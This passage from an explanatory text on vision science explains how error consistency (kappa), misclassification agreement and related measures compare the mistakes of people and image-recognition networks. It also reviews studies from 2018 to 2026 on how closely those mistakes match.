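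In the example, if the network is the copier and the person is the source, the mismatch factor is (1 − 0.5625 − 0.0625) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.83, and the copying probability is 0.22 / 0.83 = 0.27. The network is right on about 55% of the images where it does not copy. These numbers reproduce the original table. Of the 120 images that the person got right, the network copies 32 and answers 88 independently, getting 48 of those right. This gives 32 + 48 = 80 images that both got right.

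The result depends on which one is assumed to copy the other. If the person copies the network, f is 1.07 and the copying probability is 0.21. Klein, Meyen and colleagues recommend treating people as the source, and ideally choosing images hard enough that people get half of them right. At that accuracy f is always 1, so κ equals the copying probability whatever the network's accuracy. If the person is right on 75% of the images, f is 0.83 for a network that is right on 60% and 1.25 for one that is right on 90%, so the same copying probability gives the more accurate network a κ 1.5 times as large.

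κ is still limited even when people are tested at 50% accuracy. If a person is right on half of the images and a network is right on 90%, the network can have copied at most 20% of the person's marks, because copying more would give it too many errors. Its κ therefore cannot exceed 0.2, and a value near 0.2 would mean that it agrees with the person about as much as its accuracy permits.

The observers in these experiments do not actually copy each other. The model describes the pattern of marks but not its cause. It also assumes that copying is equally likely on every image, whereas real observers probably agree mostly on images that are easy or hard for everyone, like the trivial and impossible images that Meding and colleagues found. A copying probability of 0.27 therefore does not mean that the network uses the person's features on 27% of the images.

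### Intervals, tests and numbers of images

Another set of 160 images would have given a somewhat different κ. Many studies have nevertheless reported κ as a single number. Cohen's own formula for its margin of error turned out to be wrong, and Geirhos and colleagues note that influential publications still use it. Klein, Meyen and colleagues instead use the bootstrap, a standard way of estimating uncertainty by resampling the data:

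1. Draw 160 images at random from the original 160, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some images appear several times and others not at all. Keep the person's and the network's marks for each image together.
2. Calculate κ for this new set.
3. Repeat both steps thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In the example, the range is roughly 0.07 to 0.37, so the true agreement could be slight or moderate. A second network with a κ of 0.30 on the same images might not really be closer to the person.

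Klein, Meyen and colleagues test whether κ is above zero by simulating two unrelated observers. They draw a plausible accuracy for each one, based on how many images the real observer got right and wrong, then generate independent right and wrong marks and calculate κ. After many repetitions, they count how often the simulated κ is at least as far from zero as the real one. With 160 images and the accuracies in the example, unrelated observers would produce a κ between about −0.15 and 0.15 95% of the time, and would reach 0.22 in either direction only about three times in a thousand. The κ in the example is therefore clearly above chance, though its size is uncertain.

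The copying model can also help plan an experiment, because it can generate marks with any chosen κ and accuracies before anyone has taken part. The experimenter picks likely values, simulates experiments of different sizes and looks at how much the results vary. Klein, Meyen and colleagues did this with a true κ of 0.5. At 400 images the interval was still about 0.2 wide, roughly the difference between human-human and human-network agreement on modelvshuman. Intervals were wider for observers who were almost always right or almost always wrong. With few images, the estimates for these observers were also too low on average, because in some resampled sets one observer had no errors left and κ became 0.

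They then recalculated the results of modelvshuman, in which typically four to six people and 52 networks labelled 160 to 640 images per condition. Every network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the data could not distinguish one network from the next. The ranking as a whole was fairly stable, however, and the data could distinguish the top of the list from the bottom. When they compared the ranking with those from 10,000 resampled versions of the data, Kendall's τ averaged 0.88. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of networks that keep their order minus the share that swap, so about 94% of pairs kept their order.

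Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain, uses the same human answers for part of its ranking. It does not store the networks' marks, so Klein, Meyen and colleagues simulated them with the copying model. In their simulations, any network ranked second to tenth could have been the second best.

They advise collecting at least 1,000 answers from each observer and aiming for an accuracy of about 75%, and no higher than 90%. With 1,000 images and the same proportions, the interval in the example would shrink to about 0.16 to 0.28. The 75% target is higher than their recommendation that people get half the images right. It is a compromise with ordinary practice in psychophysics, where experimenters keep the task easy enough for participants to stay motivated.

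A thousand answers per condition is a lot to ask of a participant. In the 2026 study by Klein and colleagues, each participant completed 5,760 trials in two sessions of about two hours. The trials covered six presentation times and three versions of the images, so each combination had at most 384. To get reliable values for several distortions, researchers have to test fewer conditions or test each participant for many more hours.

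### Combining people and conditions

Resampling images shows how much κ depends on the choice of images, but not how much it depends on the choice of people. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group the elements of a picture, κ averaged 0.489 across the 45 pairs of ten participants, but individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A network's κ with one participant is therefore a poor guide to its κ with people in general, and an experiment with two or three participants gives an unreliable human-human ceiling.

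The order in which researchers combine their data also matters. modelvshuman calculates κ for each person within each condition, then averages over people, over the strengths of a distortion, and finally over the distortions. Pooling all the images before calculating κ would be simpler, but it can give a positive κ even when observers' errors are unrelated within each condition. Suppose two observers are each right on 90% of a lightly blurred set and 10% of a heavily blurred set of the same size, and their errors within each set are unrelated. κ is 0 for each set. When the sets are pooled, each observer is right on half the images, so the expected overlap is 0.50. The observed overlap is 0.82, which gives a κ of 0.64 only because heavy blur is hard for both observers.

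### Agreement on the wrong label

κ is the same whether two observers make the same mistake or completely different ones. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, compare this to marking a multiple-choice exam. If two students both get a question wrong, it is informative to know whether they picked the same wrong option. If they keep doing so, they may share a misunderstanding, or the questions may be misleading.

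Their measure, misclassification agreement, uses only the images that both observers got wrong. It applies Cohen's formula to the labels they chose:

MA = (share with the same wrong label − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

The share of matching labels expected by chance depends on how often each observer uses each label. In the example, the person and the network both failed on 24 images. Suppose each answered "dog" on 12 of these, "cat" on six and "bear" on six, and their labels matched on 15. Their labels would match by chance on 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375 of the images. The actual share is 15/24, or 0.625, so misclassification agreement is (0.625 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.40.

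Comparing the wrong labels that people and networks give can reveal more about features than κ does. If a person and a network both mislabel a photograph of a bird, the picture may be too blurred for either. But if both call it an airplane, something in the image, perhaps the outline of the spread wings, probably misled both.

The two measures sometimes give different results in practice. When Xu, Bikakis and colleagues compared all pairs of people and networks on modelvshuman, many pairs had a high κ but low misclassification agreement, mostly on heavily distorted images where both observers did badly. They argue that the high κ in these cases need not mean that the observers used similar strategies, since the set may have contained few images that only one of them could recognise. Other pairs had a very low κ but moderate or high misclassification agreement, mostly where both observers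 were accurate.

In the later study by Xu, Dickens and colleagues, people showed the same split. On some low-contrast images, participants agreed strongly about which ones they could recognise but much less about what to call the others. On one set of "eidolon" images, whose parts are slightly displaced, they agreed less about which images were hard, but when two people were both wrong, they very often gave the same wrong label. The researchers suggest that some distortions hide the right category and also create a "false lead" towards a particular wrong one.

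Misclassification agreement can also reveal some differences between networks better than κ does. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that are hard for networks. Inception, a CNN, differed from the other CNNs in both its internal activity and its misclassification agreement with them. κ showed this difference less clearly.

Its main weakness is that it discards most of the data. If two observers are each 75% accurate on 1,000 images, both will be wrong on only about 62 images if their errors are unrelated, and on at most 250 if their errors overlap completely. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues warn that measures of error may not be reliable for observers who are nearly always right. It also has the opposite blind spot to κ, since it ignores every image that only one of the two observers got right.

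### Comparing errors by category

Sometimes the two observers have not labelled the same images, or a published study gives only a table of how often each category was mistaken for each other one. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues designed a measure for these cases, which the later study calls class-level error divergence. For each true category, it compares the wrong labels that each observer gave:

1. Count how often the observer gave each wrong label to images of that category, and leave out the correct answers.
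2. Add 0.5 to every count, so that a label the observer happened never to use does not get a probability of zero, and turn the counts into shares.
3. Measure how far apart the two observers' shares are with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This takes the average of the two sets of shares and measures how far each set lies from it. It is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no label in common.
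4. Average the results over the categories, giving more weight to those with more errors.

Suppose a person mislabels ten dogs, calling eight "cat" and two "bear", while a network calls two "cat" and eight "bear". Without the added 0.5, the divergence for dogs would be 0.28. The 2024 version weighted each category by its number of errors, so the total grew with the number of mistakes. Xu, Dickens and colleagues divide by the total number of errors, which makes sets of different sizes easier to compare.

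Leaving out the correct answers is better than comparing ordinary confusion matrices. When two observers are both accurate, most of the counts are correct answers, so the matrices look alike even if the errors are quite different. Xu, Dickens and colleagues used this measure to compare people's mistakes across distortions, where there were no shared marks to use.

Like a confusion matrix, the divergence cannot show whether two observers fail on the same images, so it can be low even if different image properties misled them.

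Within a single set of images, κ, misclassification agreement and the class-level measure are usually strongly correlated. The correlations are weaker across different sets. The choice of measure may therefore have little effect on how networks rank on one type of distortion, but change the ranking when several types are pooled.

### Correlating the difficulty of images

Another approach estimates how hard each image is for people as a group, for instance from the share of participants who recognise it. The experimenter does the same for a network, using several trained copies or its response probabilities, and then correlates the two sets of estimates. *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior* (Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues, 2018) makes this kind of image-level comparison between people, monkeys and networks.

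A correlation between noisy measurements is lower than the correlation between the quantities themselves. If only a few people labelled each image, the estimates of difficulty are partly a matter of luck, and even a perfect model of human vision could not match them exactly. Rajalingham and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the reliability of each list:

corrected correlation = ρ(m,h) / √(ρ(m,m) × ρ(h,h))

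Here ρ(m,h) is the correlation between the model and people. To obtain the human reliability, ρ(h,h), the experimenter randomly splits the human answers into two halves, estimates the difficulty of every image from each half and correlates the two estimates. The model's reliability, ρ(m,m), comes from splitting its answers in the same way. For example, if ρ(m,h) is 0.40, ρ(m,m) is 0.90 and ρ(h,h) is 0.50, the corrected correlation is 0.40 / √(0.90 × 0.50), or about 0.60.

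Half of the answers give a less reliable estimate than all of them, so dividing by a split-half value can correct too much. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, which relates monkeys' performance on each image to the activity of cells in a late stage of the visual system, adjusts for this with the Spearman-Brown formula. The formula estimates the reliability of the full data as 2r / (1 + r), where r is the split-half value, so 0.50 becomes 0.67. The researchers repeated the calculation with 20 random splits because a single split can be unrepresentative.

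The correction also removes the effect of the model's own unreliability. If copies of the same network give very different answers, ρ(m,m) is low and dividing by it raises the result, so an erratic network can look more human-like than any single copy of it is. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), which compares models of cognition with people, instead reports the uncorrected correlation next to the human reliability as a ceiling, so readers can judge the gap themselves.

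Correlation is more closely related to κ than it may seem. *More Accurate, Less Human* shows that κ is a rescaled covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together:

κ = 2 × covariance / (p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁))

In the example, the share of images that both observers get right is 0.50, where chance would give 0.45. The covariance is the difference, 0.05, and κ is 2 × 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.22, as before. The formula also works with the share of people who recognised each image in place of one person's marks. κ is then high if the network tends to fail on the images that many people find hard.

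The ordinary correlation between the two columns of marks in the example is 0.24, so the choice of measure makes little difference here. It can make a large difference when the experimenter compares the shares of people and of network copies that recognise each image. Suppose that 90%, 70% and 50% of people recognise three images, while 60%, 40% and 20% of a network's copies do. The correlation is perfect, although the network is 30 points worse on every image. Geirhos and colleagues reject correlation as a measure of agreement. The objection is less serious for a study of features, because a network that finds the same images hard as people do may still rely on similar features, even if it is worse on all of them.

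They also object to earlier studies that pooled the participants before measuring consistency. If half the participants recognise an image from its outline and the other half fail because they attend to its texture, the image gets a difficulty of 50%, the same as if everyone were guessing between two categories. Measuring κ between individual people can reveal the difference, because images of the first kind would repeatedly divide the participants into the same two groups.

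## How far humans and networks have been found to agree

### Sixteen CNNs in 2020

The first measurements of κ between people and networks were close to zero. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen CNNs trained on ImageNet with ten people on altered images. Each person labelled 160 silhouettes (objects filled in with solid black), 160 edge drawings (only the lines that an edge-detection program finds) and 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

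On the cue-conflict images, average κ was as follows:

| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

A seventeenth network, CORnet-S, is modelled on the visual system. It passes signals through the same layers repeatedly to imitate feedback in the brain, and it had done exceptionally well on Brain-Score. Its errors were no more like people's than those of ResNet-50, which has no such loops. Its highest κ with any one person was below the lowest κ between two people. A network can therefore predict the activity of brain cells well and still fail on different images from people.

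Higher ImageNet accuracy had not brought networks much closer to people either. On cue-conflict images and edge drawings, it explained less than 1% of the variation in networks' agreement with people (κ). On silhouettes it explained about 25%, with more accurate networks agreeing more with people. On ordinary photographs more accurate networks agreed less with people, but only two people had labelled those photographs, and κ is unstable when everyone is right about 96% of the time.

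The networks agreed with one another more than people did on all three kinds of altered image. The highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers and connect them quite differently. High accuracy does not explain this agreement, since the CNNs averaged 54% on silhouettes and people averaged 75%.

In the cue-conflict figures, an answer counts as right only if it names the shape, so a network that labels the cat an elephant is marked wrong even though it has identified the texture correctly. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) uses the same rule to compare the same ten people with newer vision-language models. A low κ on these images may mean only that people classify by shape and networks by texture. The edge drawings are a useful check because they have almost no texture, and κ between people and CNNs was close to zero on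 them too.

### Fifty-two networks in 2021

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* extended the comparison to 52 networks and 17 sets of images, with 85,120 answers from 90 people. Twelve of the sets used distortions from the 2018 experiments, such as noise and low contrast. The answers for these sets were new and came from people who all labelled the same images.

Twenty-four of the networks were standard CNNs. The others included vision transformers, networks that learn from unlabelled images, networks trained to resist images designed to fool them, and networks trained on up to 940 million images. By then the best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets. A vision transformer trained on 14 million images beat the human average across all 17.

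Agreement on individual images improved much less, and how much depended on the set:

- On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), people were more accurate than most networks. The more accurate a network was, the closer its κ came to the human-human ceiling.
- On the other twelve, which included noise, low contrast, rotation and false colours, networks were more accurate than people. A large gap in κ remained, and more accurate networks did not have a higher κ.

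Sketches gave the most encouraging result. Nearly all the networks failed on the same sketches, whatever their architecture or training, while people failed on different ones. The partial exceptions were CLIP and SWSL, a group of CNNs trained on 940 million loosely labelled images. The researchers identified these as the first networks whose errors were more like people's than like standard networks'.

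The researchers tried to find out why CLIP did so well. The size of its training set did not fully explain this, because Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was very accurate but had a low κ with people. To test whether CLIP had benefited from better labels, they used it to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet training images and trained a new ResNet-50 on the new labels. This network was no more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50. The training method was not enough either, since a ResNet-50 trained the same way as CLIP did very badly on distorted images. The advantage seemed to come from combining that method with a vision transformer.

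The researchers also suggested why such different networks make the same errors. A training set contains shortcuts, which are features that happen to predict its labels, and any sufficiently flexible network will learn them. If so, two copies of one network trained on very different images should agree less than two different networks trained on the same images. ResNet-50 should also agree more with a vision transformer than with a BagNet, which can use only small patches of the picture. The researchers found evidence for both predictions. Their explanation fits the 2020 results, and it implies that two networks may agree closely only because they learned from the same photographs.

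### What the 2025 re-analysis left standing

These results had no margins of error. When Klein, Meyen and colleagues added them in 2025, the main conclusion that people agree with one another more than networks agree with people still held. Most of the differences between networks did not hold up, because the intervals described earlier overlap. On Brain-Score, the exception was the top-ranked network, a vision transformer trained with CLIP. The gap between AlexNet's 0.080 and CORnet-S's 0.066 in the 2020 figures is probably too small to be informative.

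Even with margins of error, unequal accuracies limit how high κ can go, which may explain part of the split between the two groups of image sets in 2021. Where people were more accurate than networks, a more accurate network came closer to human accuracy, so its κ had more room to rise. Once networks were more accurate than people, further gains moved them away from human accuracy and left κ less room. The near-perfect relationship between accuracy and κ on the five sets is therefore weaker evidence of human-like strategies than it looks, and the flat relationship on the other twelve is weaker evidence that better networks are no more human-like.

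### Images on which networks beat people

By 2025 the standard distortions had become too familiar to networks. Networks now learn from hundreds of millions of web images, many of them already blurred, noisy or badly compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, built six distortions that are rare on the web:

- Mosaic: small tiles, each replaced by another picture of a similar colour.
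- Glitched: shifted strips and colours, like a corrupted video.
- Vertical lines: the picture redrawn as bent vertical strokes.
- Geometric shapes: overlapping squares, circles and stars on top of the object.
- Stickers: patches of other pictures pasted over the object.
- Luminance checkerboard: a grid of alternately brightened and darkened squares.

One study tested 58 vision networks and 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers. People had 2.5 seconds to look at each image, compared with 200 ms in the earlier experiments, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Any advantage the networks had was therefore not due to people having too little time to look.

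The best network and the best person were about equally accurate on mosaics, glitched images and vertical lines, though people beat every network on the most severe vertical lines. The best network was far more accurate than the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and checkerboards. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that accept text and images, on a sample of the images, and both had difficulty with them.

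Even so, κ between people and networks ranged from about 0 to 0.4, much as it had for older networks. Li and colleagues conclude that networks now outperform people by using strategies that people do not have, probably including the use of information in the background. In a further experiment, they trained one large vision transformer on pictures with these exact distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, which supports the idea that the images contain information people miss. They think the retrained network probably relied on features people do not use.

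The accuracy results support this conclusion more strongly than the κ values do. Li and colleagues did not report margins of error for κ, and their nineteen participants gave 11,400 answers, an average of 600 each, which is below the 1,000 that Klein, Meyen and colleagues recommend. The κ range of 0 to 0.4 also covers both weak and strong networks, and for the strongest, a low κ is partly due to their being more accurate than people.

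Suppose a person is right on 300 of 400 images and a network on 380. If the person also gets 15 of the network's 20 missed images wrong, where chance would give five, κ is only 0.18. Even if they shared all 20 errors, κ would be only 0.27. If the network were also right on 300 images, a κ of 0.18 would mean that the two shared about 39 of their 100 errors each, where chance would give 25.

A κ of 0.18 is thus weak agreement for a network as accurate as the person and fairly strong agreement for one that is nearly always right. When a network is more accurate than people, κ is more informative if reported with its highest possible value and the share of the network's errors that people also make. In the example, the 85 images that only the person gets wrong are more useful than κ for inferring features, because the network must be using something in them that the person is not.

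### Whether late processing explains the gap

Networks predict the activity of cells in the visual cortex well, but they make different errors from people. This may be because networks are good models of the first stage of vision, the rapid pass of signals through the brain in the first fraction of a second. Memory, expectations and feedback might later change people's answers. Klein and colleagues call this the "reconciliation hypothesis", and they designed a 2026 experiment with brief, masked images to test it.

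If late processing makes people differ from networks, cutting it short should make people more like networks. κ should therefore be near zero when an image is shown too briefly to see, peak at some short presentation time and fall at longer ones. Klein and colleagues showed people images for six durations between 8.3 and 267 ms and compared their answers with those of ten networks, which have no equivalent of presentation time.

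Agreement between people and networks (κ) showed no peak as presentation time increased. It was about zero at 8.3 ms, when people were guessing, and on noisy and blurred images it rose with presentation time but never exceeded 0.4. From 17 ms onwards, people agreed with one another more than they did with networks. The results hardly changed when Klein and colleagues kept only the faster half of the answers, which were about 80 ms quicker on average. They conclude that late processing is unlikely to explain the gap and that networks differ from people early in vision.

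The evidence from the shortest durations is weaker than it appears. At 17 ms, people were right about 40% of the time, while the modern networks were right on more than 80% of the distorted images. A person at 40% and a network at 85% can have a κ of at most 0.21, however similar their early processing is. People also guess more when they can barely see an image, which lowers their κ with any person or network. The longer durations are a fairer test because people were more accurate, and κ still did not rise above the level found in earlier studies.

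Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not rule out feedback entirely. They suggest recording brain activity or eye movements, which would reveal a decision sooner than a button press.

Klein and colleagues also looked for a type of network that agreed with people more than others did, but found no clear trend by size, training method or training data. On blurred images, AlexNet, BagNet and EfficientNet agreed least with people, which the researchers attributed to poor robustness. That explanation does not fit EfficientNet, whose accuracy hardly fell under the distortions they used. Its κ may be low because it was more accurate than people.

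### Which families come closest

Xu and colleagues found differences between families of networks once they separated mild from severe distortions. They tested 31 networks on 14 of the 17 modelvshuman sets. For each network, they averaged κ and misclassification agreement with people, then divided by the same average between two people. A ratio of 1 means the network agrees with a person as much as another person does.

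Under mild distortion (the near-OOD regime), vision-language models and CNNs were closer to people than vision transformers were. Under severe distortion (far-OOD), vision-language models and vision transformers were about equally close to people, and both were closer than CNNs were. No network came near a ratio of 1 in either regime.

Agreement varies widely between distortions, which the averages don't show. Under severe blur and noise, κ between CNNs and people fell almost to zero, but CNNs stayed competitive on low-contrast images. Vision transformers did best on severe "eidolon" distortions, and vision-language models had an exceptionally high κ under severe blur. A ranking based on one distortion may therefore not apply to another. This may be why Klein and colleagues, who used one strength of blur and one of noise, saw no trend.

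The cause of the ranking is less clear. Most of the CNNs and vision transformers learned from ImageNet-1k, while the vision-language models learned from far larger collections of captioned web images, so the vision-language models differ from the others in training as well as design. The grouping is also loose, since Xu and colleagues count EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the vision transformers. They say they cannot tell whether architecture or training is responsible.

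The poor result for vision transformers under mild distortion needs the same caution as the LAION-C figures. These networks were often more accurate than the CNNs, and networks generally beat people on the easiest images, so some of the loss of agreement could come from accuracy alone. But accuracy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the ratio also includes misclassification agreement, which covers only images that both observers got wrong.

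### Which category gets mistaken for which

Errors can also differ in direction, as when an observer often calls cats dogs but rarely calls dogs cats. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) measures this asymmetry in the 2018 answers, which include about 83,000 from people. The paper compares people with three standard CNNs and with versions of ResNet-50 trained on distorted images.

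If an observer calls 20% of cats "dog" and 5% of dogs "cat", that pair of categories is asymmetric by 15 percentage points. The first measure, breadth, is the share of all pairs that are asymmetric at all. The second, strength, is the average size of the asymmetry among the asymmetric pairs. With 16 categories there are 120 pairs.

| | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.712 | 0.042 |
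| Networks | 0.535 | 0.141 |

For many pairs of categories, people mistake one for the other slightly more often than the reverse. Networks show this bias in fewer pairs, but it is more than three times as strong, because their errors are concentrated in a few categories. The category that people wrongly chose most often was usually the same whatever the distortion, while for networks it changed from one distortion to the next.

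The difference in strength is a firmer result than the difference in breadth. Breadth counts any asymmetry, however small, so it grows with the number of answers, and a single participant's breadth was lower than that of all participants together. Strength does not depend on pooling participants. Every participant's average strength was between 0.024 and 0.043, while the standard CNNs and the networks trained on a range of distortions were between 0.121 and 0.154.

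Training on noise or on a single distortion lowered the networks' overall asymmetry to the human level, but that score alone doesn't show how they still differed from people. Strength fell to 0.030 or below, which is lower than in people, while breadth stayed at 0.503 to 0.583.

κ can mislead in the same way. Caglar and colleagues repeated the analysis on 15 more modern networks, pooling the strengths of each distortion. They singled out those that modelvshuman ranks as most human-like on κ, including CLIP and a large vision transformer. Those networks had an average breadth of 0.495, against 0.923 for people. They were relatively good at failing on the same images as people, but the pattern of their wrong answers was still different.

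The researchers also tested whether asymmetry predicts how well a system copes as images get harder. In the real data, most of the apparent relationship disappeared once they accounted for accuracy. Their evidence that the two kinds of asymmetry have opposite effects comes mainly from simulations.

### Models that generate pictures or answer in words

A text-to-image model can classify a picture if the experimenter gives it a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption under which the model best accounts for the picture. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) tested three such models on the cue-conflict images and measured shape bias, the share of answers that match the shape among those that match either the shape or the texture. Imagen scored 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%. The human average is 96%, with individuals between 92%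 and 99%.

That was a large change from the standard CNNs, most of which favour texture. However, two observers with the same shape bias need not agree on individual images. If each follows shape on 96% of the images but they depart from it on entirely different ones, κ between them is slightly below zero.

Vision-language models that answer in free text have been harder to compare with people, and the newest figures are for accuracy. *GestaltBench* (November 2026) uses 12 families of tasks to test whether a model can combine local cues into a whole. On a set of 60 items, with the same questions and scoring for people and models, two people averaged 66.67%, while Qwen3.7-Plus scored 30.00%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.33% and GPT-5.5 18.33%.

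The gap varied a great deal between tasks. In one family the best model scored 88.24% and people 71.43%, while in another people scored 88.57% and the model 17.54%. The human figures are rough because the whole study had only seven participants, with two on the matched set. A large gap in accuracy also limits how high κ can be. If a person scored 66.67% and a model 18.33%, κ could be at most 0.20, even if the person got right every item that the model did.

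## From images that divide them to a guess about features

Error consistency (κ) summarizes a whole set of answers in one number, so it does not show which images a person and a network disagree on. To form a guess about features, the experimenter has to go back and sort the images.

### The four groups

Two observers' marks place every image in one of four groups. The earlier example of 160 images divides as follows:

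| Group | Images | Expected by chance | What a property common to the group might indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 72 | A feature that either could use |
| Only the person right | 40 | 48 | A feature that only the person uses, or one that misleads the network |
| Only the network right | 16 | 24 | A feature that only the network uses, or one that misleads the person |
| Both wrong | 24 | 16 | Missing information, or something that misleads both |

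The person and the network disagree on 56 images, fewer than the 72 expected by chance, so the size of the middle groups is not evidence that the two use different features. The experimenter has to check whether the images in a group have something in common.

The 40 images that only the person got right are best compared with the 80 that both got right. The person succeeded on all 120, so any difference between the two groups is a clue to why the network failed on the 40. Likewise, the 16 images that only the network got right are best compared with the 24 that both got wrong, because the person failed on all of them.

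### Images that land in a group by luck

An experimenter who selects images because an observer got them wrong will include some that the observer got wrong by chance. Suppose a person has an 80% chance of recognising each of 1,000 images, so that no image is harder than any other. The person will get about 200 of them wrong through random lapses. A network that recognises 90% of images, with errors independent of the person's, will get about 180 of those 200 right. The experimenter then has about 180 images that the network recognises and the person apparently cannot.

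If the person labels the 180 images again, the chance of being right on each is still 80%. The person gets about 144 right and 36 wrong, so most of the apparent disagreement disappears. After a third attempt, the person has been wrong every time on only about seven images. Anyone who had looked for a common feature in the original 180 would have been looking for a pattern in random mistakes.

The opposite list, of images the person gets right and the network gets wrong, is more reliable. The network fails on about 80 of the 800 images the person gets right, and on a retest the person is right again on about 64 of those 80. The network's failures are real, and the person can usually recognise the images. So when people are right much more often than they are wrong, a single correct answer from a person is better evidence than a single error.

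A retest also helps separate luck from real difficulty. If the person could never recognise 100 of the 180 images and the other 80 were lapses, they would fail on about 116 the second time instead of 36.

Retesting with new people is better, since someone who has already seen a picture may remember it, and one person's blind spots may not be typical. Testing several people from the start reduces the number of images selected by luck but doesn't eliminate them. If ten people are each right 80% of the time on every image, at least half of them will fail on about 33 of the 1,000 images by luck alone. Requiring at least eight of the ten to fail would reduce this to fewer than one image in a thousand, but it would also exclude images that are only moderately hard for people.

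A trained network normally gives the same answer to the same image every time, so showing it the image again adds no information. Chance affects its answers through the random elements of its training, so the equivalent of testing new people is to test several separately trained copies.

Rajalingham and colleagues built such checks into their 2018 study. To look only at the images that people find hard, they chose them using the answers of five extra people, each of whom had completed about 53,000 trials. They also measured each network's divergence against a different half of the human answers, which avoided a less obvious form of the trap. If they had compared every network with the same answers, all the networks would have seemed to beat people on any image where those people happened to do badly, and so would have seemed to diverge from people in the same way.

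### Looking for a property that predicts the group

After confirming the groups with new observers, the experimenter can list properties that might explain them, measure each property in every image, and calculate which ones predict an image's group. Suppose 30 of the 120 images that the person got right show an object as a dark shape against a bright sky, and the network fails on 24 of these (80%) but on only 16 of the other 90 (18%). As with the silhouettes in the earlier example, this suggests that the network needs surface texture.

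But objects against the sky are often far away, so the dark shapes may also be small. To separate the effects of darkness and size, the experimenter can compare small dark shapes with small, well-lit objects, or use a regression that estimates each property's contribution while holding the others fixed. Testing many properties also makes chance findings more likely. Of 100 properties that have nothing to do with the groups, about five will pass the usual 5% significance test. The experimenter should therefore pick the properties using half of the images and check that they still predict the groups in the other half.

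Rajalingham and colleagues made this kind of analysis easier by constructing their images. They rendered three-dimensional computer models of 24 objects 100 times each, at a random position, size and angle, in front of a random indoor or outdoor scene. In these 2,400 pictures, unlike in ordinary photographs, the background carried no information about the object, and size, position and angle varied independently. The pictures were also greyscale, which ruled out colour as an explanation.

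In each trial, a picture appeared for 100 ms, followed by two objects, and the viewer chose the one that had been in the picture. The 24 objects make 276 possible pairs. Online, 1,472 people gave 927,296 answers. Five macaque monkeys gave another 836,117 on touchscreens in their home cages, where a correct choice earned a drop of juice.

The researchers scored each observer with d′, a standard measure of how well someone tells things apart:

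d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate for "camel" is the share of camel pictures the observer labels "camel", and the false alarm rate is the share of other pictures the observer labels "camel". Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. An observer who guesses has a d′ of 0, and one with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2.

They first calculated one score per object and correlated the scores with those of the large group of people, correcting for noise as described earlier. The correlation was 0.97 for the five extra people and 0.90 for the monkeys. The networks, CNNs trained on ImageNet, matched the large group about as well as the monkeys did. The same objects were hard for people, monkeys and networks, and all three often confused camels with dogs.

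The researchers then focused on 240 of the pictures, for which they had about 1,400 human answers each. They subtracted the average score for each object from the score for each picture, to show whether a given camel was harder or easier to recognise than other camels. The correlation was now 0.96 for the extra people and 0.77 for the monkeys, but only 0.62 for Inception-v3, the network that came closest. Networks and people agreed that camels were hard to recognise, but often disagreed about which camels were hard.

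Sorting images into four groups treats a narrow failure the same as a complete one, so the researchers used a graded measure. They used a straight line to predict each network's score on every image from the human score, then recorded how far the actual score fell above or below the line. This difference, called the residual, is large when the network does much better or worse on an image than the human score predicts, whatever the network's overall accuracy.

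The residuals were systematic. Copies of Inception-v3 that differed only in their random initial weights and the order of their training images shared 79% of the variation in their residuals, after correction for noise. Inception-v3 shared 70% with CNNs of quite different designs, and 57% with copies of itself trained further on computer-generated pictures. The extra training therefore changed where the network disagreed with people more than a different architecture did.

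After finding that the disagreement was systematic, the researchers looked for an explanation in the pictures on which people and networks differed most, but saw nothing that set these pictures apart. They then tested the object's size, its distance from the centre, how far it was turned from its usual view, and its contrast with the background. Together these four properties explained only about 10% of the variation in the residuals, and none explained as much as 5% alone.

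The four properties do affect recognition. People, monkeys and Inception-v3 all did better when the object was large, central and in a familiar pose. But the properties affected all three in much the same way, so they could not explain why the three disagreed. Other simple explanations remain possible, because the four properties did not include texture or the clarity of the outline.

They also gave the network a retina-like input that was sharp only in the centre, changed the final step that turns its internal activity into an answer, and trained it on pictures like those in the test. None of the changes significantly improved its match with people, and training it only on computer-generated pictures made the match worse.

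### The smallest patch that people can recognise

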